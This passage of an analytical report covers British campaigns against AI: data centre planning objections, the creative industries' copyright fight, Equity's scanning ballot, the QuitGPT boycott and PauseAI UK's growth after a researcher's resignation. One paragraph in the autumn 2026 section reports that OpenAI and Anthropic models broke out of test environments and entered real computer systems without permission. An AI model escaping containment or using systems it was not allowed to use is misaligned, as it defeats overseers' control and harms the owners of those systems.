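National groups bring local ones lawyers and experience from earlier cases. A residents' group may only ever fight one application, whereas Global Action Plan and Foxglove could use in Bedfordshire what they had learned in Buckinghamshire less than a year before. National groups can also try to change the rules. In February 2026 Foxglove and other organisations wrote to Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, about the national policy statement that will guide decisions on the largest sites. The letter, Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), asked for the statement to deal properly with energy use and environmental damage, and noted that the industry had already been talking to the government.

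The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) in October, and anyone can comment until 8 January 2027. It particularly invites responses from communities where developers are considering a site. The consultation may matter more for Great Torrington than the council's vote, because ministers would use the final statement to judge a scheme like Xlinks'.

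All of these methods are older than the AI boom. Lancashire County Council refused two fracking applications in 2015 after local protests, and ministers overturned one of the refusals the following year. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Sarah Finch, who had opposed an oil development in Surrey, because the development's environmental assessment should have counted the emissions from burning the oil. The Bedfordshire case is also about emissions that a council did not assess. But these similarities are weak evidence that data centre campaigners learned their methods from earlier campaigns, because objectors all have the same few options under planning law and could have found them without studying fracking.

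### The case for building

The government's main argument for building data centres in Britain is security. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) warns that the NHS, defence and other critical services are coming to depend on AI, and that Britain cannot rely entirely on overseas computers. Domestic sites would give it more options in a global shortage of computing power. The Treasury also thinks new demand may spread the electricity system's fixed costs over more users, lowering bills.

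Under the covenant, developers of the most important projects must agree a local investment plan, use water sparingly and report their consumption every year if they want quicker grid connections. The covenant does not bind other developers. Xlinks makes a similar offer in Devon, where it has suggested public open space, a fitness centre or an electric bus depot. It says north Devon's mild climate would let the campus use less energy and water than in many other places.

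Security is a good reason to have some data centres in Britain, but it doesn't settle where they should go or who should own them. An Amazon data centre in Bedfordshire is still controlled by an American company. The government also has some choice about which projects to approve. The Ecologist puts the commercial capacity already running or entering the planning system at about 12 GW, twice what ministers want by 2030. Many of those proposals will never be built because they lack money or a grid connection, so the real surplus is smaller.

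Jobs are a weaker argument for building data centres. The industry body techUK projects 40,200 permanent jobs in British data centres by 2035, while Verdant, a think tank aligned with the Green Party, expects about 10,400. The government called Verdant's method misleading, and techUK said its sample was too small. But the jobs Xlinks has promised work out at 0.4 to 0.8 per megawatt, below even Verdant's average of 1.2 for planned sites and far below the 8.5 that techUK assumes. Clark and colleagues also describe the number of jobs as modest for the size and cost of the buildings, citing a £10 billion campus in Northumberland that should directly create 400.

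Opposition to data centres in the United States gives British developers reason to worry. Data Center Watch, a project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. For the next three months, it estimated a combined total of $98 billion. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of protest, because they use the full announced value of each project and a delay can have several causes. Votes are clearer evidence. *Buckle Up! The Great Data-Centre Revolt Is Coming to the UK* (Buller, 2026) reports that Americans in ten states voted on 41 data centre measures in November 2026 and sided with the opponents in all but one. An industry taskforce that included people from Nvidia and Microsoft has concluded that Britain has about 12 months to win public consent before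 the same thing happens there.

### AI or the building?

Many of the residents' objections would apply equally to a warehouse or a power station. TechRadar's *‘This is rural. This is country. Leave it as it is’* takes its title from an objection to a 600 MW site in London's green belt, and the objection doesn't mention AI. *Sleepless in Slough* (Spain, 2026) found that people in the town, which has about 40 data centres, complain of strange noises that ruin their quality of life. The Devon petition covers batteries as well as data centres and would still allow construction in the growth zones, so it is probably not motivated by opposition to AI itself.

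Other campaigners do object to AI. Andrew, who is fighting a data centre at Auchtertool in Fife, belongs to a network of artists and told Socialist Worker that AI "threatens the very existence" of people in the creative industries. Paul, from the Devon group, called the Xlinks campus a "nod to the billionaires" and said it wouldn't be for local people's use. He was one of the 35 who had taken a coach to Pull the Plug's march. But people who give up a Saturday to march against AI in London are probably not typical of the 600 who stood outside the council.

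Planning law also hides some of the hostility to AI, because residents who want to win have to write about noise and hedgerows even if they are angrier about Amazon or their children's job prospects. Their letters are a poor guide to what they think of the technology. Conversations like Royle's are better, though Socialist Worker had an incentive to quote the most political people it met. Most people probably join because of the building, and some probably come to object to the industry after dealing with it. The secret letter in Devon would have encouraged that wider objection.

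The difference between residents' aims and those of the campaigns against AI development matters most when residents win. If Xlinks moved its campus to another county, most people in Great Torrington could stop campaigning, but PauseAI would be no closer to a pause. Pull the Plug has more to gain in the town, where people learned of the £13.8 billion project after their council had endorsed it and are likely to be receptive to the idea that the public should decide.

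## Creative workers' copyright campaign and the QuitGPT boycott

Residents can delay a data centre because its developer needs permission to build. Creative workers have similar leverage over AI companies, at least in principle, because the companies need permission to copy their work. Since late 2024, British writers, musicians and artists have fought a government plan to weaken that protection, and actors have bargained separately over the use of their faces and voices. In early 2026, American activists tried a consumer boycott of ChatGPT, called QuitGPT. Some artists also joined the London marches, but these campaigns rely much more on legal and financial pressure than on street protest.

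### The opt-out plan

To train a model, a developer copies huge numbers of texts, pictures or recordings. In Britain, developers normally need a licence from the copyright owners to do this, unless the law makes an exception. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing the law. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, create a broad exception for data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of material), or create that exception but let owners opt out. Ministers preferred the last option, along with rules to make developers more open about what they had used. They hoped it would attract AI companies that might otherwise train their models in countries with looser laws.

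Under an opt-out, owners who say nothing are treated as having consented. A novelist who had never heard of the rule would lose the right to refuse, and one who knew about it would need to mark every copy of every book in a way the companies' software could read. Photographers would find this even harder, because their pictures spread to websites they don't control. Ministers later accepted that the technical tools for opting out did not yet meet all owners' needs.

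### From template letters to an empty book

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, many copied or adapted from campaigners' templates. Only 3% of respondents backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to public opinion, since people with a grievance are the most likely to answer a consultation and templates make answering easy. The responses did show that the creative industries could organise, and officials had to read every one.

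Paul McCartney and Elton John also fought the plan, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Famous artists attract attention that an illustrator would not, but they can also best afford to lose some income. Five organisations represented a wider group of authors, musicians, performers, illustrators and photographers. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network, they published a joint report on how generative AI was affecting creative workers and used it to launch a campaign for new regulation.

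The campaign's best-known stunts came from Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI models trained with permission. In February 2025 he organised a silent album by more than 1,000 musicians, whose track titles spelled out a demand that the government not legalise music theft. He repeated the idea in print at the London Book Fair in March 2026. *Don't Steal This Book* contained only the names of about 10,000 writers, including Kazuo Ishiguro and Philippa Gregory (downthetubes, *Don’t Steal This Book*). The back cover carried almost the same demand as the album, with "book theft" in place of "music theft" (Mouriquand 2026, *Don’t Steal This Book*).

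Anyone who picked up the book could see what the protesters objected to and whom they blamed. The publishing trade also supported the protesters. The Publishers Association promoted the book on its stand, where the MP Valerie Vaz came across it (Vaz, 2026, in *Don't Steal This Book*), and Oxford University Press declared its support in *Emphasizing our expertise and community at London Book Fair 2026* (2026). Publishers and authors agree that AI companies should pay, but they may agree less about how to divide the money. Some respondents to the consultation were already worried that licensing would mostly benefit large organisations.

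Some people in the book trade did not expect to keep AI out. Publishers Weekly (2026) called a remark by Keith Riegert, the head of an American publishing group, the fair's most divisive moment. He said that "anyone who isn’t AI literate is probably unemployable". Riegert later said that the toll on people terrified him.

### The Equity vote

Actors could apply pressure more directly, by refusing to be scanned. Film producers scan performers' faces and bodies to create digital doubles for crowd scenes, stunts and de-aging, and performers wanted guarantees about how the scans would later be used with AI. In December 2025 their union, Equity, asked more than 7,700 actors, stunt performers and dancers whether they were prepared to refuse scanning on set. Tabahriti reported for Reuters that 75% voted and 99.6% of those voters said yes, which comes to about 5,750 people.

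Actors can refuse to be scanned, whereas authors can't take back books that companies have already copied. But Equity's vote did not authorise actors to refuse, because it was an indicative ballot, which only tests opinion. IBC pointed out that the union would need a second, statutory ballot before members could legally take industrial action. Pact, the producers' trade body, replied that most productions don't scan performers and that it had offered terms in line with those in other countries, according to iAfrica. If scanning is that rare, a refusal would have disrupted few productions, but Pact would also have given up little by accepting limits on it.

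Six months later Equity's agreement with Pact still contained no AI protections, according to The Canary (2026). By then the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA had negotiated stronger protections, including a requirement for consent to AI dubbing. Equity had sent a delegation to Los Angeles that April to follow the talks. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, called the American terms a minimum that Pact and the streaming companies had to meet (Wiggin).

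On 17 November 2026 Equity announced the first collective AI protections in British film and television (Creamer, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, 2026). Producers would have to get an actor's permission for each project that used their digital replica, and could no longer ask for "blanket consent" to all future uses (Cedar News, *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’*, 2026). Nearly 8,000 members had until 30 November to vote on the offer, which Equity recommended.

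The same offer would raise some minimum fees, by 24.1% over three years for films with budgets above £50 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). A vote to accept it would therefore not show how much members cared about the AI terms. The talks had been deadlocked over AI, so the scanning ballot probably helped get those terms into the offer. But the American deal also made it harder for Pact to argue that such rules were unworkable.

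### What ministers gave up, and what they kept

On 18 March 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option" on copyright reform. It would not change the law until it was confident that reform would work for both the creative and AI industries. Ministers also proposed to end the copyright that Britain, unusually, grants to works made by a computer with no human author. They promised work on labelling AI-generated content and a consultation on digital replicas, which might lead to a new legal right over one's face and voice.

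The Contentious Politics of AI Network counted this as a victory for the artists' campaign. Commercial law firms were more cautious. Addleshaw Goddard called it a pause and reset, Osborne Clarke advised that all the options were still open, and Hogan Lovells noted that the government might still consider a narrower exception for certain uses. Ministers had also declined to intervene in the licensing market or to make developers disclose their training data.

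Progress since then has been slow. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty of disclosure and passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a reply. The government answered in August that it was still considering what role greater transparency could play. The consultation on digital replicas was due that summer but had not started by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked when it would start and which minister was responsible for the subject. In late November, Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen signed an open letter calling for "personality rights" (TechRadar, *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*).

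Copyright law is roughly what it was in December 2024, and it protects creative workers less than they might hope. British copyright covers only copying in Britain, and the companies that build the largest models mostly train them abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, it dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Getty lost most of its remaining claims in the High Court in 2025 and took part of the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Australia was meanwhile considering an opt-out of its own, which could give developers another place to train.

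### Why they retreated

The government's first explanation was that most respondents to the consultation had rejected its plan. It also admitted that it did not know how much investment a new exception would bring to Britain, or how much good that investment would do. Both reasons are believable, but ministers had known most of this for a year.

In 2025 the House of Lords, led on this issue by the film director Beeban Kidron, repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose the works they had used, and the Commons repeatedly removed the amendment. The two Houses settled on a compromise that gave the government until 18 March 2026 to publish an economic assessment of its four options and a report on copyright and AI (Slaughter and May, 2026). Ministers then had to defend the opt-out with evidence or drop it. The creative industries share the credit with the Lords, because their anger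 had caused the stand-off.

Publishers and record companies lobbied to keep their rights, while technology companies lobbied for an exception. But some in the AI and research sectors also disliked the government's compromise, the opt-out, because it would have been more restrictive than the rules in rival countries and so might not have attracted anyone. The compromise was easy to abandon because one industry hated it and the other did not much want it.

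The empty book almost certainly came too late to matter. It appeared eight days before the announcement, and Stephens (2026) wrote in *Copyright and AI Training* that ministers had been backing away from the plan for months. Most plausibly, creative workers had made the plan politically damaging by mid-2025, the Lords prevented ministers from leaving it undecided, and too few AI companies supported it strongly enough to save it.

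Creative workers also had an advantage that PauseAI lacks, because ministers could grant their request by leaving the law as it was. When they have asked for new laws, such as the duty of disclosure, they have waited as long as other campaigners.

### QuitGPT's case against OpenAI

QuitGPT began in early 2026, soon after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. The organisers, some of them anonymous, describe themselves as democracy activists. On its website, QuitGPT also says that Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and that the US immigration agency ICE screens job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The organisers also object to a political fund Brockman backs, which opposes candidates who want to regulate AI.

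QuitGPT's organisers asked people to cancel their subscriptions, stop using ChatGPT and tell others to do the same. The boycott would end when OpenAI's executives committed to stop giving money to Trump, the Republicans and the anti-regulation fund. Like Just Stop Oil's first demand, this demand is easy to check, but it doesn't cover how OpenAI develops AI.

The campaign took up a second issue at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. *Cancel ChatGPT* (Farrant, 2026) describes a surge in support for the boycott after the deal. In London, Pull the Plug put up posters about AI in warfare at OpenAI's office. Altman soon acknowledged that OpenAI "shouldn’t have rushed" the deal and planned to amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according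 to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. This was a concession of a sort, but it responded to a much wider public row and did nothing about donations.

QuitGPT's tone was lighter than that of most AI protests. An organiser interviewed in psstpsst's *Raving Against the Machine* mentioned the memes on its page and a QuitGPT rave at the University of California, Berkeley. The organiser also said that hackers had taken the website down three or four times.

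### How many people quit

In February the organisers reported more than 17,000 pledges from people who had cancelled ChatGPT or intended to, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. They claimed a total of 1.5 million people by 2 March, later 2.5 million, and four million by June. These figures don't show that cancellations grew, because the organisers had changed what they counted, and the later totals include people who shared a post about the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) quotes QuitGPT describing its sources as website signatures, shares on social media and "credible app usage data", so the same person could easily be counted in all three.

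According to independent estimates by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The number of Americans using ChatGPT daily is a better guide, because the percentage rise in removals depends on how few people normally delete the app in a day. Daily use in the US was only 2% lower than a week earlier, and worldwide it rose 3% on the Monday.

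The departures cannot all be credited to QuitGPT. The Pentagon deal was widely reported that weekend, and many people would have deleted the app without hearing of an organised boycott.

### What a boycott needs

A boycott hurts a company if enough customers leave, if they have somewhere else to go, and if investors or the press notice. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman based his case for QuitGPT mainly on the second condition. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, and that cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds. His examples were the Nestlé boycott of 1977 and the American boycott of Bud Light in 2023. Bud Light fits his argument well, since drinkers only had to choose another beer, and it soon lost its place as the country's bestselling beer. Nestlé is a weaker example because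 campaigners asked people to avoid a company with a great many products, and needed seven years to reach an agreement on how it marketed baby milk.

TechRadar's reporter thought leaving ChatGPT was harder than changing brands of drink or shoes, because people have built it into their work and private lives. Rivals benefit from making the switch easier, and Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing a user's stored information from another chatbot.

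The size of ChatGPT's user base is a bigger problem for the boycott. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, so even four million people are less than half of one per cent of the total. Most users pay nothing. When one of them leaves, OpenAI may save money in the short run because it no longer has to answer their questions, but it also loses a possible subscriber and someone to show adverts to.

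A subscriber on the standard $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year. The table compares the revenue lost in three cases with the $14 billion that Bregman expected OpenAI to lose in 2026. The middle case is only an illustration, in which one in ten of the claimed four million was a paying customer who left.

| Paying subscribers who cancel | Revenue lost in a year | Compared with a $14 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
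| 17,000 (every early pledge) | $4.1 million | 0.03% |
| 400,000 (one in ten of those claimed in June) | $96 million | 0.7% |
| 4 million (everyone claimed in June) | $960 million | 6.9% |

The QuitGPT boycott seems unlikely to bankrupt OpenAI, although its organisers argued that the company was losing so much money that a boycott could "push OpenAI over the edge". Investors who were prepared to cover a loss of $14 billion would probably cover one of $14.1 billion. Even the most generous estimate of the boycott's effect, which is certainly too high, would not be enough to bankrupt the company.

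Scott Galloway, whose campaign to unsubscribe from big technology companies inspired QuitGPT, was more realistic, telling Fortune (2026) that he had become a serious student of economic strikes and that "most don’t work". But a boycott can work through embarrassment as well as lost sales. Brayden King, an American sociologist who studied boycotts of large companies between 1990 and 2005, found that they were more likely to give way when the press paid attention. OpenAI had more reason to worry about such publicity after it reportedly filed in June for a stock market flotation, because investors would want subscriber numbers to grow.

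### Leaving ChatGPT for Claude

QuitGPT's website recommended several smaller, more private chatbots, as well as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's revenue from app subscriptions had risen by 28% one day and 25% the next as the Pentagon row broke.

Switching from one AI company to another achieves nothing for someone who fears superintelligence, because the money still goes to a company in the race to build it. Guido Reichstadter had held his hunger strike outside Anthropic's office only five months earlier. Anthropic had also objected to particular military uses of its models, not to military work in general. When The New Arab asked an expert named Davidovic whether any public AI platform was completely ethical, she replied, "I don't think so," though she gave Anthropic credit for being explicit about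 its limits.

A better argument for switching is that if a company gains customers by refusing a contract, its rivals learn that restraint can be profitable. If Brockman stopped financing the campaign against regulation, American states might also find it easier to pass AI laws, which could slow development a little. Any slowdown would be an indirect result of the boycott, whose supporters mostly wanted to punish a company for its politics.

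The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed something much closer to a protest against AI itself. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published in September, Marcus (2026) called on the public to boycott all generative AI, arguing that the leading laboratories were doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous without public consent". Moving to Claude would not meet his demand, so his boycott lacks the easy substitute that Bregman thought essential. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day would have to give up far more to join it than to switch to another chatbot.

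## Autumn 2026: a resignation, a surge of sign-ups and larger marches

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning because he thought the leading AI companies were behaving recklessly. Ten days later a London newspaper reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK. In June the chapter could rely on perhaps 100 people to come to an event. It had spent three years recruiting a few people at a time through talks, leaflets and conferences. Most of the new supporters seem to have joined because of Coxon's announcement.

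### The warning from inside Anthropic

Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade (Overton, *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, 2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By Sunday he had appeared on American national television (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

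ABC News calls him a former safety researcher, but Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, says he reportedly worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. The difference matters a little because people expect safety researchers to worry about AI, while a pretraining researcher would be criticising work he had contributed to.

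Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Within days people were combining the two warnings. Foot wrote of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which attaches Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date and shortens ten years to about four.

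In the summer before the posts, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. Foot attributes the surge in support to these stories as well as to the extinction warnings, and nobody can really separate their effects. Coxon's prediction of systems that could "hack anything" must have sounded less far-fetched to people who had just read about the break-ins.

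Other insiders had already spoken up, with less effect on PauseAI UK. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is better evidence of what people in the industry think than one resignation, but Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said that everything "completely changed" in the week of Coxon's posts. Those posts were much closer than the letter to what Jasper meant by a moral shock, because Coxon wrote about everybody dying and named the companies he held responsible.

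Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios. After that, it was hard to portray slower development as something only people outside the industry wanted. But a slowdown is a much weaker demand than PauseAI's, because companies could still build superintelligence, only later. The executives' calls also make it harder to tell what caused the sign-ups, since anyone who joined in late September could have been responding to them.

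### Downing Street and the sign-up forms

PauseAI UK was well prepared when Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September. *PauseCon London 2026*, the event page for PauseAI's latest training conference, advertised a weekend of workshops on community building, social media and digital organising, a session where volunteers could practise canvassing, and a panel with British politicians on Monday 7 September. The chapter therefore had a group of volunteers in or near London who had just rehearsed talking to strangers about AI.

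PauseAI UK also had a plan, published in June, for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The chapter would call a march, and its volunteers would spread the sign-up page and press newspapers to mention a global pause in every major article. In the autumn it was responding to a series of posts rather than a catastrophe, but it followed at least the first part of the plan.

The emergency protest took place at the gates of Downing Street about a week after the resignation. Foot, who interviewed Miller there, dates it to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK dates it to the Wednesday. Tuesday is more likely, since Foot seems to have been present. He doesn't say how many people came.

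One of the organisers was Laiba Rehman, who had put her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester on hold to work on AI safety. She believes that AI could cause human extinction within two years, and told Huck in *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she cries about it a few times a week. A chapter with so little money depends on people this committed, though most of those who filled in a form that month were probably much less so.

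The figure of "tens of thousands" comes from Foot, who doesn't say who counted or what people had signed. PauseAI UK presumably did the counting, because nobody else would have had access to the forms. The total could include people who joined a mailing list, registered for a protest or offered to volunteer, which are different levels of commitment. Some of the new supporters may not live in Britain, since Coxon's audience was worldwide and PauseAI's chapters share their sign-up systems.

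Even so, the number is large for PauseAI. About two years after its founding, it reported just over 600 members across all its chapters. "Tens of thousands" must mean at least 20,000, more than thirty times as many, though those members had probably done more than complete a form.

The low turnout in November is a better guide to what signing up meant. Roughly three-quarters of those who registered for the June 2025 protest came. If 20,000 people signed up in September 2026 and all of the roughly 1,000 November marchers were among them, one in 20 came. The comparison is a bit unfair, because people had registered for a particular afternoon in June 2025, while many of those who signed up in September were joining a cause and may have lived hours from London. But it fits McAdam's finding that agreeing with a cause is seldom enough to make people take part. A frightened person in Leeds who knows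 no other member needs a local group before their sign-up is of much use to PauseAI.

PauseAI seems to have gained more from the alarm than other groups did, and its name probably helped. PauseAI UK had written in June that its name recognition and search ranking were crucial assets, because the group grows automatically as more people worry about AI. Coxon had called for greater coordination within the industry, according to Kanchwala, but readers who searched for something more drastic would have found PauseAI.

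### Why people believe insiders

"Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot. PauseAI had been warning about extinction since 2023, but now someone from Anthropic was giving the same warning.

An insider has seen systems that the public hasn't and has heard what colleagues say in private. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so a researcher who resigned and attacked them was presumably risking money as well as his career. People are readier to believe a claim when the speaker risks or sacrifices something to make it, which is also why hunger strikers seem sincere.

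Protesters can now use this credibility. A commuter who would dismiss a student's warning about the end of the world might take it seriously if the student quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic. Reporters can also ask the company whether its own employee is right.

However, Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what his colleagues believe. He was very well placed to know that, but a belief can be sincere and common throughout a company and still be wrong, and training today's models doesn't teach anyone what a superintelligent system would do. Coxon is a much better witness to the race between AI companies, since he had worked at both of the companies he accused of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety.

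Some sceptics think such warnings are marketing. AI companies have sometimes emphasised the threat their technology poses to humanity, and Fortune notes that critics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. An investor might conclude that a system powerful enough to end the world would also be useful to businesses. Other sceptics suspected political brinkmanship between the United States and China. Coxon insisted that his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Miller found the suspicion "totally understandable" and said he wished the whole thing were a hoax.

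The marketing theory explains the chief executives' calls for a slowdown better than it explains Coxon, because the executives kept their jobs and their companies went on building. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to do it through a departing employee who accuses it of gambling with their lives, or a senior scientist who admits that it has no plan. Still, knowing a company's motive doesn't establish whether the danger is real, since a company can exaggerate a real risk for profit or sincerely warn of one that doesn't exist.

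### The march of 21 November

PauseAI UK's next big event was a march on Saturday 21 November. People walked from the BBC's headquarters to the entrance of Downing Street, according to *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. One placard read, roughly, "Mind the AI safety gap", after the London Underground announcement. Another called AI the stupidest way to die.

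Gallows humour had become part of the group's style, although PauseAI UK prefers a measured tone and hopeful images. A photograph that Huck published in October shows protesters with a spinning "Wheel of P(doom)", named after the slang term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. "We're OK" is the only good outcome visible on the wheel.

In February the marchers had gone from one company's office to the next, calling on chief executives to support a pause. This time PauseAI UK addressed the government. Anadolu Ajansı reports that speakers asked ministers to prepare stricter regulation, while Mills says they demanded a formal moratorium on advanced AI until democratic controls and safety measures that others can verify are in place. The speakers may have asked for both, but a minister could meet the first request with a modest bill without granting the second.

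In June the chapter had set a goal of holding a protest at least twice as large as February's within about six months. If the higher estimates are right, it easily succeeded, and without the partners who had helped draw the crowd to King's Cross in February.

### How many people came

No independent body seems to have counted these crowds. The table gives the published estimates for the main British protests against AI development since 2023.

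| Date | Place | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| November 2023 | Not specified | About 20 | A commenter on PauseAI UK's review |
| May 2024 | Not specified | About 20 | The same commenter |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | About 75 | The same commenter |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | A couple of hundred | The lowest press estimate |
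| | | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| | | 500 | Pull the Plug, according to Miller |
| | | "Thousands" | A volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds" | Anadolu Ajansı |
| | | Nearly 1,000 | CiudadCCS |
| | | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds" | Mills and Royle |

Some of the disagreement about February comes from people counting different things. Miller said PauseAI usually reports the largest number present at any one moment. A total for the whole day would be higher, because people arrive late and leave early, and Pull the Plug's 500 may be a total of that kind. Miller also said the February crowd had grown too big for anyone to see all at once, which made his own estimate of 300 "highly uncertain". The claim of "thousands" is much harder to defend, since both main organisers gave far lower numbers.

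The November turnout figures are largely compatible, because a crowd of 900 could be described as either "hundreds" or "nearly 1,000". But the higher estimates may both have come from PauseAI, which Mills cites for the claim that this was its largest rally, so it is safer to treat 1,000 as the maximum.

### Do the protests double every seven months?

In June 2026 PauseAI UK claimed that its protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, with attendance doubling about every seven months. In one of its scenarios this continues as AI itself improves. The claim is easy to test. The doubling time is the time between two protests divided by the number of doublings, and the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the later crowd divided by the earlier one:

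doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(later crowd ÷ earlier crowd)

From 300 people to 1,000 is a factor of 3.33, or 1.74 doublings. The two marches were 8.7 months apart, so attendance doubled about every five months. The answer changes a lot with the choice of crowds:

| Earlier crowd | Later crowd | Months between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (November 2023) | 300 (February 2026) | 28 | 7.2 months |
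| 20 (November 2023) | 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's share) | 28 | 9.6 months |
| 300 (February 2026) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 8.7 | 5.0 months |
| 150 (February 2026, PauseAI's share) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 8.7 | 3.2 months |
| 300 (February 2026) | 500 (November 2026, a low reading of "hundreds") | 8.7 | 11.9 months |

The first row probably shows roughly where the seven months came from. It depends on crediting PauseAI with everyone at a march that it held jointly with Pull the Plug and other groups. The commenter who questioned Miller's review noticed this. Because Miller had said that the two main groups were equally represented, the commenter put PauseAI's share at 150, and he gave the sequence of crowds as 20, 20, 40 and 150. That was "not clearly" a seven-month doubling, he wrote. (His 40 doesn't match his own estimate of 75 for June 2025, and he warned that he had written quickly.)

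Miller accepted most of this. He thought 150 was a little low, since many people had come for both groups, but agreed that 300 could overstate the trend. He had not meant seven months as a precise figure, only to show that the protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up. He added that attendance always depends strongly on the work put into organising, and that the February 2025 protest was small because he had been busy. That explanation is sensible, but it weakens the idea that progress in AI determines how fast the protests grow, because the curve also partly reflects how much free time he had.

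The November march isn't good evidence of exponential growth, even though PauseAI reported more than the roughly 710 people that doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced by then. A group growing exponentially grows in proportion to its size. If every ten members bring in one more each month, 100 members gain ten people and 1,000 members gain 100. Coxon's posts instead sent people to PauseAI from outside, all at once, and would have done so whether the group had 100 reliable volunteers or 300.

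Growth of that kind is a step. Any two crowds of different sizes give a doubling time, even if the whole increase happened in one week, but that figure doesn't predict the size of the next march. After a step, attendance can stay at the new level, fall as people lose interest, or keep rising if the newcomers recruit their friends. Miller's description fits a step well. He told Foot that the campaign had followed an exponential curve for three years and that "suddenly last week" everything was different.

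Another PauseAI UK model fits the autumn better than the doubling claim does. In this model, the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and more people pass their threshold as AI improves. A resignation that 100 million people hear about is a large amount of evidence in one day, so the model predicts a jump. But it gives no reason to expect a steady doubling time, and it explains worry about AI rather than the much larger step of joining a march.

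PauseAI's next march without a fresh shock will be a better test than the December march, which Pull the Plug organised for a different coalition. If the seven-month doubling rule holds from a starting point of 1,000, PauseAI should draw about 2,000 people in June 2027 and reach the million marchers in Miller's scenario in the autumn of 2032. Even doubling every five months would take until early 2031. Both dates fall after the end of the decade, by which Coxon's colleagues reportedly fear that AI could have killed everyone. PauseAI UK therefore needs more shocks to reach a million marchers in time, as its own scenario assumes.

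### What the government said

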